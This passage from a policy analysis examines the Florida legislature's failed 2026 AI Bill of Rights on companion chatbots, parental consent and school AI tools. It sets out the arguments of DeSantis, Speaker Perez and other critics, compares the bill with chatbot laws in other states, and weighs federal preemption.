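After the bill first failed, Leek told WPTV's *Not dead yet* that anyone planning to wait for Congress "better be prepared to wait a very long time". DeSantis went further, saying that "big tech won't let Congress do anything". Martinez's *Mind the Gap*, published in a University of Miami law journal, noted that Congress had taken up many AI bills but passed no comprehensive law to regulate the technology.

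Leek's version is easier to defend because he needed to show only that Congress was slow, while DeSantis was making a claim about why. It also holds up if Congress eventually acts, because a federal law could then displace Florida's. On this view, acting early would make companies comply for some years with a state law that might not last, but waiting would leave children without its protections for those years.

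DeSantis also argued that the state had a duty to act. In his State of the State address in January, he spoke of a responsibility to see that new technologies "develop in ways that are moral and ethical", WPTV reported. At the Sarasota roundtable, he said that some of AI's advocates seemed to relish the idea of machines displacing people and running a society that nobody could control, and that he wanted no part of it.

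Bloomberg Government's *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on ‘Real Perils’ of AI, Data Centers* (2026) described DeSantis as resisting President Trump's effort to stop states from regulating AI.

Florida had laws to build on. Its 2021 Parents' Bill of Rights recognizes parents' right to direct their children's upbringing, education and health care, but it is aimed mainly at government and schools, so it is little help to a parent in a dispute with a chatbot company. The 2024 social media law was a closer model because it required private companies to get a parent's consent for some teenagers' accounts.

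Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, wrote in the Miami Herald's *House speaker failed Florida’s parents by blocking AI Bill of Rights* that Florida lawmakers often say they want to keep parents in control, but the House had missed a chance to do it. He also argued that states have routinely stepped in when technology moves faster than federal policy.

The House had accepted one state law about AI and children a few weeks earlier. In March DeSantis signed HB 1159, which made offenses involving AI-generated child sexual abuse material a second-degree felony. A criminal penalty for individuals is very different from duties for companies, but the law shows that House members did not object to every state measure on AI.

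The governor's last argument was about the power of AI companies, which he called the "wealthiest, most powerful companies in the history of the world". He predicted that voters would ask House members why they were "siding with big tech against the people of this state". Term limits kept DeSantis off the ballot in November, so this was a warning to other Republicans. It also challenged the House's motives but did not address any doubts members had about the bill's details.

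Senate leaders avoided this kind of language. Albritton praised private innovation, promised not to stand in the way of technology and said that the bill struck "the right balance". His memo before the special session again emphasized "safeguarding Florida's children", according to the Miami Herald's *Florida lawmakers return to tackle AI regulation amid pressure from DeSantis*. A senator could agree with this without sharing DeSantis's view of the industry, which may have helped the bill get 37 votes.

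### What the bill would have added to existing law

One objection to the bill is that Florida didn't need it. Uthmeier opened his criminal investigation under existing law a week before the special session. Most of Garcia's claims, also brought under existing law, survived a motion to dismiss.

The objection is right about some of the bill's provisions, but it is much less persuasive for the rules on children's accounts.

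| Duty in the bill | What existing law provides | What the bill would have added |
|---|---|---|
| A parent's consent to a minor's companion chatbot account | Federal law requires a parent's consent before online services collect personal data from children under 13 | Consent to the account itself, up to age 17 |
| Parental controls and alerts about self-harm or violence | No specific duty; families can sue after an injury | A duty to offer them before anyone is hurt |
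| Notices that a bot is not human | A ban on deceptive business practices | A fixed hourly rule, with no need to prove deception |
| Reasonable measures against sexual material for minors | Negligence and product claims, usually after an injury; criminal law on child sexual abuse material | A standing duty for platforms |
| Limits on selling or disclosing personal data | The federal rule for children under 13; a state privacy law that covers certain very large companies | A broad ban for AI companies of any size |
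| Consent to commercial AI-made likenesses | Florida already requires consent to commercial use of a likeness | Very little |
| No AI contracts with certain foreign-linked companies | A ban on contracts that give such companies access to personal identifying information | The same ban for all AI products |
| Notice, opt-outs and age limits for AI in schools | A general right of parents to object to classroom materials | Specific rules for AI teaching tools |

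The main difference is timing. A negligence suit usually begins after someone has been harmed, and the family then has to prove that the company's conduct caused the harm. Under the bill, the state could have acted because a platform had knowingly opened a 15-year-old's account without parental consent, even if she had not been harmed. Existing law gives her parents no right to be asked for consent or to read the conversations.

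The bill would have changed enforcement less, because the attorney general can already investigate deceptive practices and sue for penalties or an injunction. The bill's higher penalties would have mattered more to small companies than to OpenAI, unless a court counted a large number of violations.

The objection is stronger than it was in April because Uthmeier sued OpenAI on June 1, a month after the House let the bill die (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The state relies on the same trade-practices act that the bill would have used. It accuses OpenAI of negligence, misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, failing to warn Floridians about its dangers and creating a public nuisance (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

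On September 28 Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what he wants. OpenAI would have to:

- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
- stop misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is
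- curb the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person
- stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged
- develop no new models without independent safety guardrails

Uthmeier wants to go well beyond the bill in several respects. He wants to keep minors off ChatGPT altogether, whereas the Senate would have let a 16-year-old use a companion chatbot with a parent's consent. The Senate would also have required a notice that the chatbot is not human, but Uthmeier wants to change the way it talks. If a court can order all this under existing law, Florida needed a new statute less than DeSantis suggested.

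But it is far from clear that a court will. The parties first had to settle which court should hear the case, and a federal judge did not send it back to state court until September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). There was no reported ruling on the injunction by early December. An injunction would also bind only OpenAI, whereas a statute can cover the whole industry. Responding to the motion, the company's spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", although this does not mean that OpenAI supported this bill.

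Uthmeier himself does not seem to think that existing law is enough. In September he said he would push for criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). Espy's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier argued companies must answer for how they design and control the technology. His proposal addresses the problem that the Florida State shooting raised, which the Senate's bill would have done almost nothing about.

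## The Speaker's case for leaving AI to the federal government

Perez had been saying since December that he objected to Florida writing the rules for AI. But he told reporters on April 28, according to WGCU, that "we want to protect children too", and he said DeSantis was "not wrong for wanting that".

### Why Perez wanted Florida to wait

In December, Perez told the News Service of Florida that states should not get involved in "national technology policy". He said that Trump had approached AI as a matter of national security and that the House should not be "negating the president's opinion". He said much the same in April, calling the issue "bigger than just one state or one part of the country".

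Perez's position has a good argument behind it, though he never spelled it out. Chatbot companies usually offer the same service in every state, so a Florida law may change the service for people elsewhere who have no vote in Florida. The appeal to national security is weaker. It suits a dispute over how companies build their most powerful models, but it has little to do with whether a parent must approve a 15-year-old's account.

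Perez also relied on the president's request for a single standard. WUSF's *President Donald Trump eyes AI regulation amid Florida attention* (2025) quotes a December 8 post in which Trump wrote, "There must be only One Rulebook," and said no company could be expected to get "50 Approvals" whenever it wanted to do something. In a television interview in April, Perez said that neither Trump's executive order nor the proposed federal legislation contained a mandate for states to "have 50 different proposals on artificial intelligence", according to WLRN's *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026).

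This is a weak legal argument, because states don't need a federal mandate to legislate, and the bill didn't require companies to get anyone's approval before releasing a product. The remark makes more sense as an argument for waiting, because if a national standard is coming, companies that rebuild their products for Florida may soon have to rebuild them again. DeSantis answered in December that Congress had not proposed a standard, only a ten-year block on state rules that he called "an AI amnesty".

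Others in the House shared Perez's preference for a federal approach to AI. Sam Garrison, the Republican in line to succeed him as Speaker, said in April that he hoped and expected the federal government would take the lead. The House's Democratic leader, Fentrice Driskell, had also preferred a national approach in December, including on children's safety, according to WPTV's *From chatbots to deepfakes*. The position was therefore not just Republican deference to a Republican president.

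The Speaker's most sweeping remark came in February, when he said he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech", according to ClickOrlando's *‘Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights’ frozen in Florida House*. He didn't say what those concerns were. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation of technology, has made the argument more fully. Bakich quotes him in *Laurel Lee Discusses the Federalization of AI Regulations* as saying that states sometimes "lack the technical capability" to regulate AI and the information to do it properly.

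The bill's text gives Perez some support. It did not define "violation" for chatbot platforms, which made the size of the penalties hard to predict. But a second chamber's committees exist partly to catch such gaps, and no House committee reviewed the bill.

Perez did not rule out a state law at that point. He told reporters that the federal government had "first dibs", according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, but said of House action, "I wouldn't say it's a never". His case later came to depend on his prediction that the federal government would act. By March he expressed confidence that the White House would step in "at the right time" to protect children, as quoted in Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed ‘AI Bill of Rights’*, and in April he expected Congress to act "soon".

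### Artificial Intelligence Week

In a memo on November 18, 2025, before the session began, Perez named the week of December 8 "Artificial Intelligence Week" and told House subcommittee leaders to consider the technology's good and bad effects. He acknowledged that AI could "harm emotionally vulnerable users" but warned that, as with social media, "short-term legislative choices can have serious long-term consequences", according to WFSU's *The Florida House will take a deep dive into artificial intelligence* (2025). He might have meant that lawmakers had regulated social media too hastily or that they had left it alone too long.

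The House scheduled 14 committee hearings over three days. Members planned to discuss, among other things:

- the effect of data centers on electric utilities
- AI's challenges for the workforce
- its use in emergency management
- its effect on the practice of law
- its use in schools, health care, agriculture and criminal justice

Florida Phoenix's *‘AI Week’ crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025) reported that the hearings were for discussion, not setting policy. Perez's spokeswoman, Amelia Angleton, said any conversation about "a larger regulatory framework" belonged at the federal level.

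One AI bill did advance that week when the Insurance & Banking Subcommittee unanimously approved HB 527 on December 9, according to Palm Beach County's *State Legislative Update* (2025). The bill would have let insurers use AI to help process claims but required a qualified person to sign off on any decision to deny or reduce one. State insurance officials would have enforced the rule.

Florida Senate staff also used a little of the material from that week. Their analysis of SB 2-D lists the AI tools that Florida schools use most, citing a University of Florida researcher's December 10 presentation to a House subcommittee.

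HB 527 suggests a more careful position than "anything in tech". A state that already supervises insurers can decide how they use software without regulating AI in general. On this view, lawmakers could also punish people who make AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as they did in March, because states already write criminal law.

But the bill's main chatbot rule also drew on ordinary state law. It would have barred a platform from "entering into a contract" with a minor without a parent's consent, and states have long decided when children can make binding contracts. A Speaker who accepted HB 527 could have cut the bill down to that rule without giving up much of his principle.

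### Testing the patchwork argument

According to the Miami Herald, Perez argued that a national framework would avoid a "patchwork", the term critics of state AI laws use for fifty differing sets of rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made the same argument in Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), saying he wants "one national framework so we can avoid a patchwork".

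Chatbots are a fair test of it because many states have regulated them. Eleven had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). The table compares Florida's bill with four of those laws. California's and New York's were in force throughout 2026, while Oregon's and Washington's take effect on January 1, 2027. The details come from the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* and, for Oregon and Washington, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026).

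| State | Chatbots covered | "Not human" notices | Parent's consent | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida (bill only) | Companions that remember, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a personal dialogue; nearly all bots for the notices | All users, at the start and every hour | Required up to age 17 | The state; also minors, over the account rules |
| California | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Anyone who would otherwise be misled; known minors every three hours | Not required | People injured by a violation |
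| New York | AI companions | All users, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | Not required | The attorney general |
| Oregon | Those designed to simulate a relationship, with three features much like Florida's | Anyone who would otherwise think it human; likely minors every three hours | Not required | Private parties |
| Washington | Those able to sustain a relationship | All users, at the start and every three hours; minors every hour | Not required | Injured parties |

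Suppose a 16-year-old chats with an AI for three and a half hours without a pause, and the company knows her age. Florida and Washington would require four notices, one at the start and one after each full hour. New York would require two. California and Oregon would require the company to tell her she is talking to AI, then remind her at the three-hour mark and suggest she take a break.

A single message shown at the start and every hour would satisfy all five sets of rules if it told the user that the chatbot is not human and that she should take a break. Gluck expects Washington's rule alone may lead some companies to show hourly notices to everyone. Florida's bill would have gone further for adults than any of the eleven enacted laws, none of which requires hourly reminders for adults, judging by the intervals in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

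The patchwork argument fails for notices. If a company used Florida's schedule nationwide, adults in California would see more pop-ups than their legislature requires. That is a small nuisance, and the company could avoid it by setting the interval based on the user's location.

The Speaker's case is not much stronger on self-harm. California, Oregon and Washington all require companies to detect signs of suicidal thinking and direct users to crisis services. Washington also covers eating disorders, and Oregon requires further intervention if a user keeps expressing distress. A company could write one protocol that meets all of these requirements. Florida's bill would also have required it to alert consenting parents when a child spoke of harming themselves or others.

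### Where the strictest rule is not enough

Florida's parental consent rule would have been harder to apply nationwide. As of February 20, 2026, no state had enacted a consent rule for chatbots, according to AVPA (2026), a trade group for companies that provide age checks. A company could have adopted Florida's rule everywhere, since none of the other four laws forbids it. But it would then have lost every teenager whose parent refused or never answered, even in states that did not require consent. It would also have needed a way to identify parents and give them copies of conversations. Most companies would probably have built a separate sign-up process for Florida instead.

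The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) lists consent proposals in Florida, Missouri and Vermont, and stricter proposals in Arizona, Maine and Virginia to keep minors off companion chatbots altogether. If one of the bans had become law, a company that wanted a single national policy would have had to exclude minors everywhere. That policy would have been simple to run, but it would have applied the strictest state's rule to families across the country.

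A precaution taken to comply with one state's age rules can also create an obligation in another. California's extra duties apply when a company knows that a user is a minor, while Oregon's apply when it has reason to believe so. If a user keeps mentioning tenth grade, the company should probably start the reminders for minors under Oregon's law. If it took the same approach in Florida, marking the account as a likely minor's and adjusting the content it showed, it might have had to begin closing the account. Florida's bill required platforms to terminate accounts they treated as a minor's "for purposes of targeting content or advertising" unless a parent had consented. A user who was really a 19-year-old helping his brother with homework would have had 90 days to dispute the termination.

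Nor can a company choose who sues it. Imagine that a faulty update removes the notices for a day:

- In California, an injured user could claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.
- In New York, the attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day.
- In Washington, an injured party could claim actual damages, which a court could increase up to threefold, subject to a $25,000 cap, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.
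- In Florida, the Department of Legal Affairs could have sought up to $50,000 per violation.

Good software prevents the fault in every state, but a company's lawyers would still have to prepare for each kind of case. Reporting would add a small duplication, because a company would have to produce two documents with much the same numbers. From July 2027, California requires an annual report to its suicide prevention office and limits what the report may contain. Oregon requires one to be posted publicly.

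The best example for Perez's side is a 2026 Tennessee law that makes it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. A company can turn a notice on or off by state, but it can't easily train a different model for each one. One state's training rule may therefore apply nationwide in practice, though Florida's bill contained no such rule.

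A company could have obeyed all the duties compared here, because none requires something another state forbids. The real objection is that it would have had to meet them all together, and Florida would have added the most demanding one.

People who follow these laws professionally disagree about how bad the situation is. Earlier in 2026, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described "a rapidly emerging patchwork". By June it had published Eichen and Leong, who called the laws "broadly similar", and MultiState thought states might be moving toward a consensus on their own. The Florida bill provides some evidence of that movement. Leek's first version defined companion chatbots in nearly the same words as California's law, and the February rewrite came closer to the three-part test that Oregon adopted in March. Compliance is easier when states copy each other's definitions, even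 if their laws still differ in other ways.

### A burden without a number

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, wrote to the Senate in January to oppose the bill. Its state policy manager, Tom Mann, said it would increase "compliance burdens without delivering clear safety benefits". The association has an interest in the outcome, and it was already suing to block Florida's social media law. Mann did not quantify the burden in his statement, and neither did Perez when he spoke of fifty proposals.

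A useful estimate of the cost of a patchwork would have to count only the extra amount companies pay because state laws differ, for separate sign-up processes, additional reports and more legal advice. It would leave out the cost of checking ages, contacting parents and supplying transcripts, which companies would also pay under a federal law. The extra expenses would probably burden small companies most, because they have fewer users to spread them across. Without a measured figure, nobody can say whether these expenses outweigh the benefit of acting sooner, and Perez's argument holds only if they are fairly large.

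### Going first

Supporters of the bill replied that states have often legislated before Congress did. California's chatbot law was already in force when the Florida Senate first voted.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired a congressional task force on AI, pointed to data privacy in Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws* (2025). States acted first, Congress did not follow, and companies ended up with competing state laws. Early state action on AI can cause the same problem if Congress does not follow with a federal law.

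This is a fair warning, but Obernolte addressed it to Congress. The privacy example shows what happens when federal lawmakers don't act. It is much less clear that residents would have been better off if their states had also waited. Florida passed its own privacy law in 2023 rather than wait for Congress.

Perez's case therefore depends a good deal on whether the federal government acts "soon". Representative Anna Eskamani, an Orlando Democrat, told reporters on April 28 that the federal government was "not going to move on it", and blamed the influence of technology companies and the White House. In June, a bipartisan draft in the US House drew "withering criticism from key Democrats and Republicans", according to Fortune (2026).

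## Critics who found the bill too broad or too weak

Perez's objection applied to almost any state law on AI companies, but other critics objected to the wording of this bill. A technology trade group and a free-market advocacy group thought it covered far too much, while Senator Erin Grall, the only senator to vote against it in both sessions, thought it did far too little. Both complaints had some merit, and they mostly concerned different parts of the bill.

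### Did the bill cover weather apps?

In *Profile in Courage* (2026), the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes and lighter regulation, praised Perez for blocking the bill. The group called the bill's definition of AI "bizarrely broad" and warned that its requirements could have applied even to weather apps. The definition covered any machine-based system that makes predictions for objectives that humans set, which includes weather apps.

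The bill's definition of AI is not unusual. It matches the first sentence of the definition in the federal National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, a school rule from September 2026, also uses it. The definition imposes no duties by itself, so its effect depends on which rules use it. The parental consent rule would have applied to companion chatbots, so a child would not have needed consent to use a weather app. The Alliance greatly overstated that rule when it wrote of consent requirements for "minors using AI systems".

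The bill's data rule could still have applied to the app. Its maker "implements" AI and so could not have sold users' names and locations together. Whether that is an onerous burden or the purpose of a privacy rule depends on one's view of selling such data.

The Alliance also predicted a "show-your-papers system" in which users would have to prove their age with official identification or biometric data. The bill didn't require any particular age check, and it penalized platforms only for knowing or reckless breaches of the account rules. But it didn't define "reckless", so a cautious company might have asked for identification anyway.

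### Assistants with a memory

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group that opposed the bill in January, told senators in a letter that four terms were too vague: "artificial intelligence", "artificial intelligence technology company", "bot" and "companion chatbot" (CCIA, 2026). It said they would cover customer-service chats, workplace software, educational platforms and accessibility tools.

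CCIA was writing about the version Leek filed in December. The Senate later narrowed the definition of a companion chatbot, but the bill might still have covered general assistants with memory, depending on what counts as an "unprompted or unsolicited" emotional question.

Suppose a user tells an assistant that her dog has died, and it asks how she is coping. The company could argue that she prompted the question by raising the subject, while the state could argue that she had not asked for it and that it went, in the bill's words, "beyond a direct response". The state's reading fits the wording slightly better. It would also classify most assistants that remember their users as companion chatbots, because the bill's definition depended on what a system was capable of doing. The exclusion for research and technical assistance would not have exempted these assistants, since it covered only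 chatbots with no other use.

Neither group raised a wider problem that would have been a much better example than the weather app. The bill defined a companion chatbot platform as any platform that "allows a user to engage with companion chatbots", and required a parent's consent for an account on the platform. If a social network added a companion character, a 16-year-old would apparently have needed consent for her whole account, even if she never spoke to the character.

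### A furniture store and a bank's chatbot

CCIA had good grounds for its complaint about the term "artificial intelligence technology company", because the definition included any business that "implements" AI. The data rule protected "users", whom the bill defined as Florida residents who access a website, app or other online service. The bill did not require them to be using the company's AI, and it did not define "personal information".

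A furniture store might use AI to forecast how many sofas to stock. If a customer orders one on the store's website, the store gives her name and address to a delivery company. Read literally, the rule prohibits this because the store has disclosed a user's personal information without deidentifying it, even though the driver needs her address to deliver the sofa. The exception that Leek added in March, for disclosures that federal law specifically authorizes, might have helped a hospital sharing medical records, but probably not the store.

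An attorney general would be unlikely to sue over a sofa, and a judge might read the rule more narrowly to avoid such a result. But the store would have had to rely on their good sense, and would have faced a penalty of up to $50,000 per violation if it guessed wrong.

The notice rule was also broad, but it would have been much easier to comply with. A customer who spent ten minutes asking a bank's chatbot about a fee would have seen one notice, and another if she came back after lunch. Someone who chatted for two and a half hours would have seen three. The hourly requirement would not have affected most routine questions.

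The bank could fairly object that the notice was compulsory even if nobody could have mistaken the chatbot for a person. Leek told senators that companion chatbots "are not the bots that you may run into" when asking a routine question on a website, according to WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026). That is a good defense of the rules on children's accounts, which excluded chatbots used only for customer service, but not of the notice rule, which covered the bots he was describing.

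### How far the Senate met the industry's complaints

Some supporters of the bill also wanted clearer wording. At the first committee hearing in January, Senator Carlos Guillermo Smith, an Orlando Democrat, asked for better definitions of AI and chatbots. Leek said he expected parts of the bill to be "tightened", according to WUWF's *Florida Senate committee backs AI 'Bill of Rights'* (2026).

The February rewrite addressed part of CCIA's complaint about workplace software and educational platforms by exempting employees' internal bots and teaching tools. Its cure period partly met CCIA's request for a chance to correct good-faith errors before penalties applied, though the Department of Legal Affairs could decline to offer it.

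The rewrite also let companies defend themselves by showing that they followed recognized standards for managing AI risk. But the bill mistakenly refers to the "AI Risk Management Framework, ISO 42001" as one document. The framework is voluntary guidance from a US government agency, while ISO 42001 is a separate international standard, so a company could not tell whether it needed to follow both.

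The day before the special session, CCIA (2026) was still criticizing "vague and expansive definitions of AI" and did not mention any of these changes. It also said the bill lacked standards tied to specific harms. That criticism is fair for the data rule, but not for the requirement to alert parents when a child talks of self-harm.

CCIA had a better point about AI-made likenesses. It worried that technology companies would be liable for what their customers did with general-purpose tools. A company whose software merely generated a picture would have had a good defense, because the bill applied to whoever publicly used the likeness for commercial purposes. A website that displayed an advertisement containing the picture would have been more exposed to liability. Florida law protects broadcasters, newspapers and magazines from damages if they run a paid advertisement without knowing that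 consent is missing, and the bill kept that protection but did not extend it to online services. The bill would have carried over a gap that already exists for ordinary photographs.

### Grall's objection

The Florida Senate's *Committee Vote Record* (2026) shows that Grall, a Republican, voted for the rewrite in the Appropriations Committee on February 18. A week later, she filed her amendment to its school rules. Leek had submitted the final replacement text only the afternoon before the committee met, and the school section was new, so she had little time to review it before voting.

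In March she focused on schools, but by April she was objecting to the whole bill. Costeines reported that she told senators its words did not "match up with actual rights that people will have" when they face harm. She thought it would do "more harm than good" because people would believe lawmakers had taken meaningful action when they had not.

The clause denying that the list created any new rights strongly supports her. The list included a parent's right to "supervise, access, limit, and control" a child's use of AI, but the enforceable rules behind it covered only companion chatbots and school tools. If a 12-year-old used an image generator at home, the bill would have listed her father's right to control that use without requiring any company to help him.

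Some of the enforceable rules had gaps as well. Only the department could sue over bots and data, so an adult misled by a bot would have gained no new right to sue. The rules on children's accounts applied to Florida "residents", whom the bill defined as people who had lived in the state for more than six months of the past year. A child whose family moved to Tampa in June would apparently have had no protection under those rules until December. The bot and data rules had no such waiting period.

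If Grall meant that the bill did nothing, however, she overstated her case. The bill would have imposed a real penalty on a platform that knowingly opened an account for a child without a parent's consent, and it would have allowed the child to sue.

Brodeur defended the April bill by appealing to its principles, saying among other things that "parents should know what their children are using". This did little to answer Grall, who questioned whether the text delivered on such principles. Senator Gayle Harrell had given a better answer in March, when she called the bill "the beginning of a whole conversation" that would take years, according to Russon (2026), in *Senate passes AI Bill of Rights as lawmakers debate parental opt-out*. On that view, lawmakers could pass a modest law and strengthen it later. Grall replied that a modest law with a grand title would have "lulled parents" into thinking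 their children were safe, but nobody offered evidence on how parents would react.

Senator Don Gaetz voted no in March and yes in April, and he doesn't appear to have explained the switch publicly. WUSF and Russon both reported his March vote without giving a reason, and Costeines did not mention him in the report on the April vote. Senate leaders had presented the two bills as identical, so a change in the text does not explain the switch.

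### Opt-in or opt-out

Grall called the bill's opt-out for AI teaching tools "permissive". The bill set no minimum time between notifying parents and giving the student a login, so a school could have done both on the same day. A parent who missed the notice would have consented by default.

Grall argued in March that busy parents would overlook the notice, and that AI was too serious to treat "like all of the other opt-outs" in Florida law. According to the Florida Senate's staff analysis, the state already lets parents opt out of lessons on reproductive health and of some data collection. Grall wanted schools to ask first about lessons on AIDS as well as about AI. The Florida Senate's *SB 1090* (2026), an education bill that FSBA (2026), the state's school boards association, lists under her name, would have required written consent before those lessons.

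Leek replied that some students with disabilities and some who were learning English already relied on AI in class. He feared that if schools had to wait for parents' permission, those whose parents weren't paying attention would lose that help.

Both senators were worried about parents who don't reply. Suppose a school writes to the parents of 100 sixth graders, and 30 approve, 10 object and 60 don't reply. Under an opt-out rule 90 students would use the tool, compared with 30 under an opt-in rule. The disagreement is entirely about the 60 students whose parents didn't reply.

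Leek's concern was reasonable, but it did not require an opt-out for everyone. His substitute amendment exempted language support and disability aids from the limit on AI before grade 6. He could have exempted them from an opt-in too, though those students' parents would then have had less say.

Grall's text also had problems. Its ban before grade 6 had no exceptions, so a third grader who had just arrived from Haiti could not have used an AI translation tool at school. It left out private prekindergarten providers, which Leek's version covered. It required schools to give parents "the opportunity to opt in", but did not explicitly prohibit students from using an AI tool without permission.

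Florida has since adopted her approach for public and charter schools. In September, the State Board of Education approved rules on AI in schools and state colleges (Goñi-Lessan, *State board approves artificial intelligence guidelines for K-12 Schools, colleges*, 2026). Parents will have to opt in before students interact directly with AI teaching tools (Saunders, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*, 2026). A July draft had let parents opt in or out (The Capitolist, *Parental Choice Provided for Artificial Intelligence Tools in Schools*, 2026).

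The text that went to the board requires schools to offer a comparable tool without AI to students whose parents don't opt in. It has no exception to the opt-in for students with disabilities or English learners, so Leek's concern fully applies to it. It requires extra review of AI tools for children in prekindergarten through grade 5, instead of the ban Grall wanted. Unlike the bill, it does not cover private schools.

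Collecting permissions also takes staff time. Andrew Spar, president of the state's main teachers' union, supported guidelines that protect children but asked that educators not get more work without more support (Waagmeester, 2026, *DeSantis administration moving to regulate AI from Pre-K to PhD*). Districts have until July 1, 2027, to comply, so it is too early to know how many parents will answer.

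### What amendments could have fixed

Senators could have cured most of these faults without giving up the bill's main aims.

| Fault | Possible amendment |
|---|---|
| The data rule reached any business that used AI | Limit it to information that people give to an AI system, and allow disclosures needed to fill an order |
| Even obvious bots needed notices | Require a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human |
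| One chatbot feature could make a whole service subject to parental consent | Require consent for that feature alone |
| The meaning of an "unprompted" question was unclear | State whether a follow-up question counts |
| Websites lacked the protection that newspapers have over likenesses in advertisements | Extend that protection to online services |
| Children new to Florida had to wait six months for protection | Cover any child living in the state |
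| The list of rights promised more than the rules delivered | Delete the list, or write a rule for each right |
| A parent's silence counted as permission at school | Require an opt-in, except for language support and disability aids |

Senators could have made most of these changes without choosing between Grall and the industry. Letting a furniture store arrange a delivery, for example, would have taken nothing away from parents. The main exception was writing a rule for every listed right, which would have enlarged a bill that CCIA already thought too large. Rewording the bill also could not have satisfied CCIA's objection to separate state laws.

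The Senate had a second chance to make these changes in April. Its leaders brought back the March text instead, which made quick passage easier but kept all the faults that Grall and the industry had pointed out.

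## Whether federal policy stood in Florida's way

No federal AI law barred Florida from passing the bill in April 2026. President Trump's December 2025 executive order threatened states with lawsuits and lost funding over their AI laws, but federal agencies had missed most of its deadlines by the time the House refused to act. Florida still ran some risk of a later federal challenge, mainly over the parts of the bill that weren't about children.

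### What can displace a state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, puts the Constitution, federal statutes made under it, and treaties above state law. Judges in every state must follow them when a state law conflicts. Congress can displace state law explicitly in a statute or by implication, for example if a company could not obey both the federal law and the state one. A federal agency's regulation can have the same effect if Congress gave the agency the power to make it.

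An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work for him, and it does not override state law on its own. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research institute LawAI, wrote that Trump's order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". Trump could tell officials to sue states, withhold money from them or start writing federal rules, but the officials would need legal authority for each step. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reflects this limit by requiring officials to act consistently with existing law.

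Florida Senate staff wrote in an April 24 analysis, available to lawmakers before the special session, that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. They also summarized the order's instructions to each agency.

The closest thing to a federal obstacle was the existing privacy law for children under 13, which overrides inconsistent state rules. Florida's consent rule went further, so it seems to add to the federal rule without contradicting it. A company could still have argued otherwise in court. It could also have challenged parts of the bill under the First Amendment, whatever Trump's AI policy was.

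### The Justice Department's task force

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order named two grounds for these lawsuits and also allowed challenges to any law the attorney general considers "otherwise unlawful".

One ground for challenging a state law is that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Bullock thought this argument would probably fail against the best-known state AI laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law is generally valid unless it deliberately favors businesses inside the state.

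Because Florida's bill would have put the same duties on a chatbot company in Tampa as on one in San Francisco, the task force would have needed an older test, from a 1970 case about cantaloupes. That test lets a court strike down an even-handed law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. To strike down Florida's bill, a judge would have had to decide that parental controls and self-harm alerts were worth very little. Bullock noted that even in 1970 the justices distinguished the rule on cantaloupes from safety laws, which states have long been free to make.

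The other ground is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law. Bullock expected the task force to find few good cases of this kind, because there was little federal AI regulation for a state law to conflict with. Companies could also have brought such suits, but he knew of none against the most prominent laws.

The task force had no Florida law to challenge until the state enacted one. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on January 9, but it had filed no lawsuits when the legal site JD Supra's *March 2026* (2026) reviewed the order's upcoming deadlines. On April 24, the day Brodeur filed SB 2-D, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described technology companies and state legislators as still eager to see which laws the task force would challenge.

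The Justice Department has since supported a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, according to Stateline. By July, Colorado's legislature had repealed the disputed provision.

The department's next move, in August, concerned a state law closer in subject to Florida's bill. The new Minnesota law bars websites, apps and software from letting users "nudify" or sexually alter images with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued to block it, and on August 18 the department filed a statement in the case (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department took no position on whether the judge should suspend the law, but argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry. The judge heard arguments the next day and said he would rule soon.

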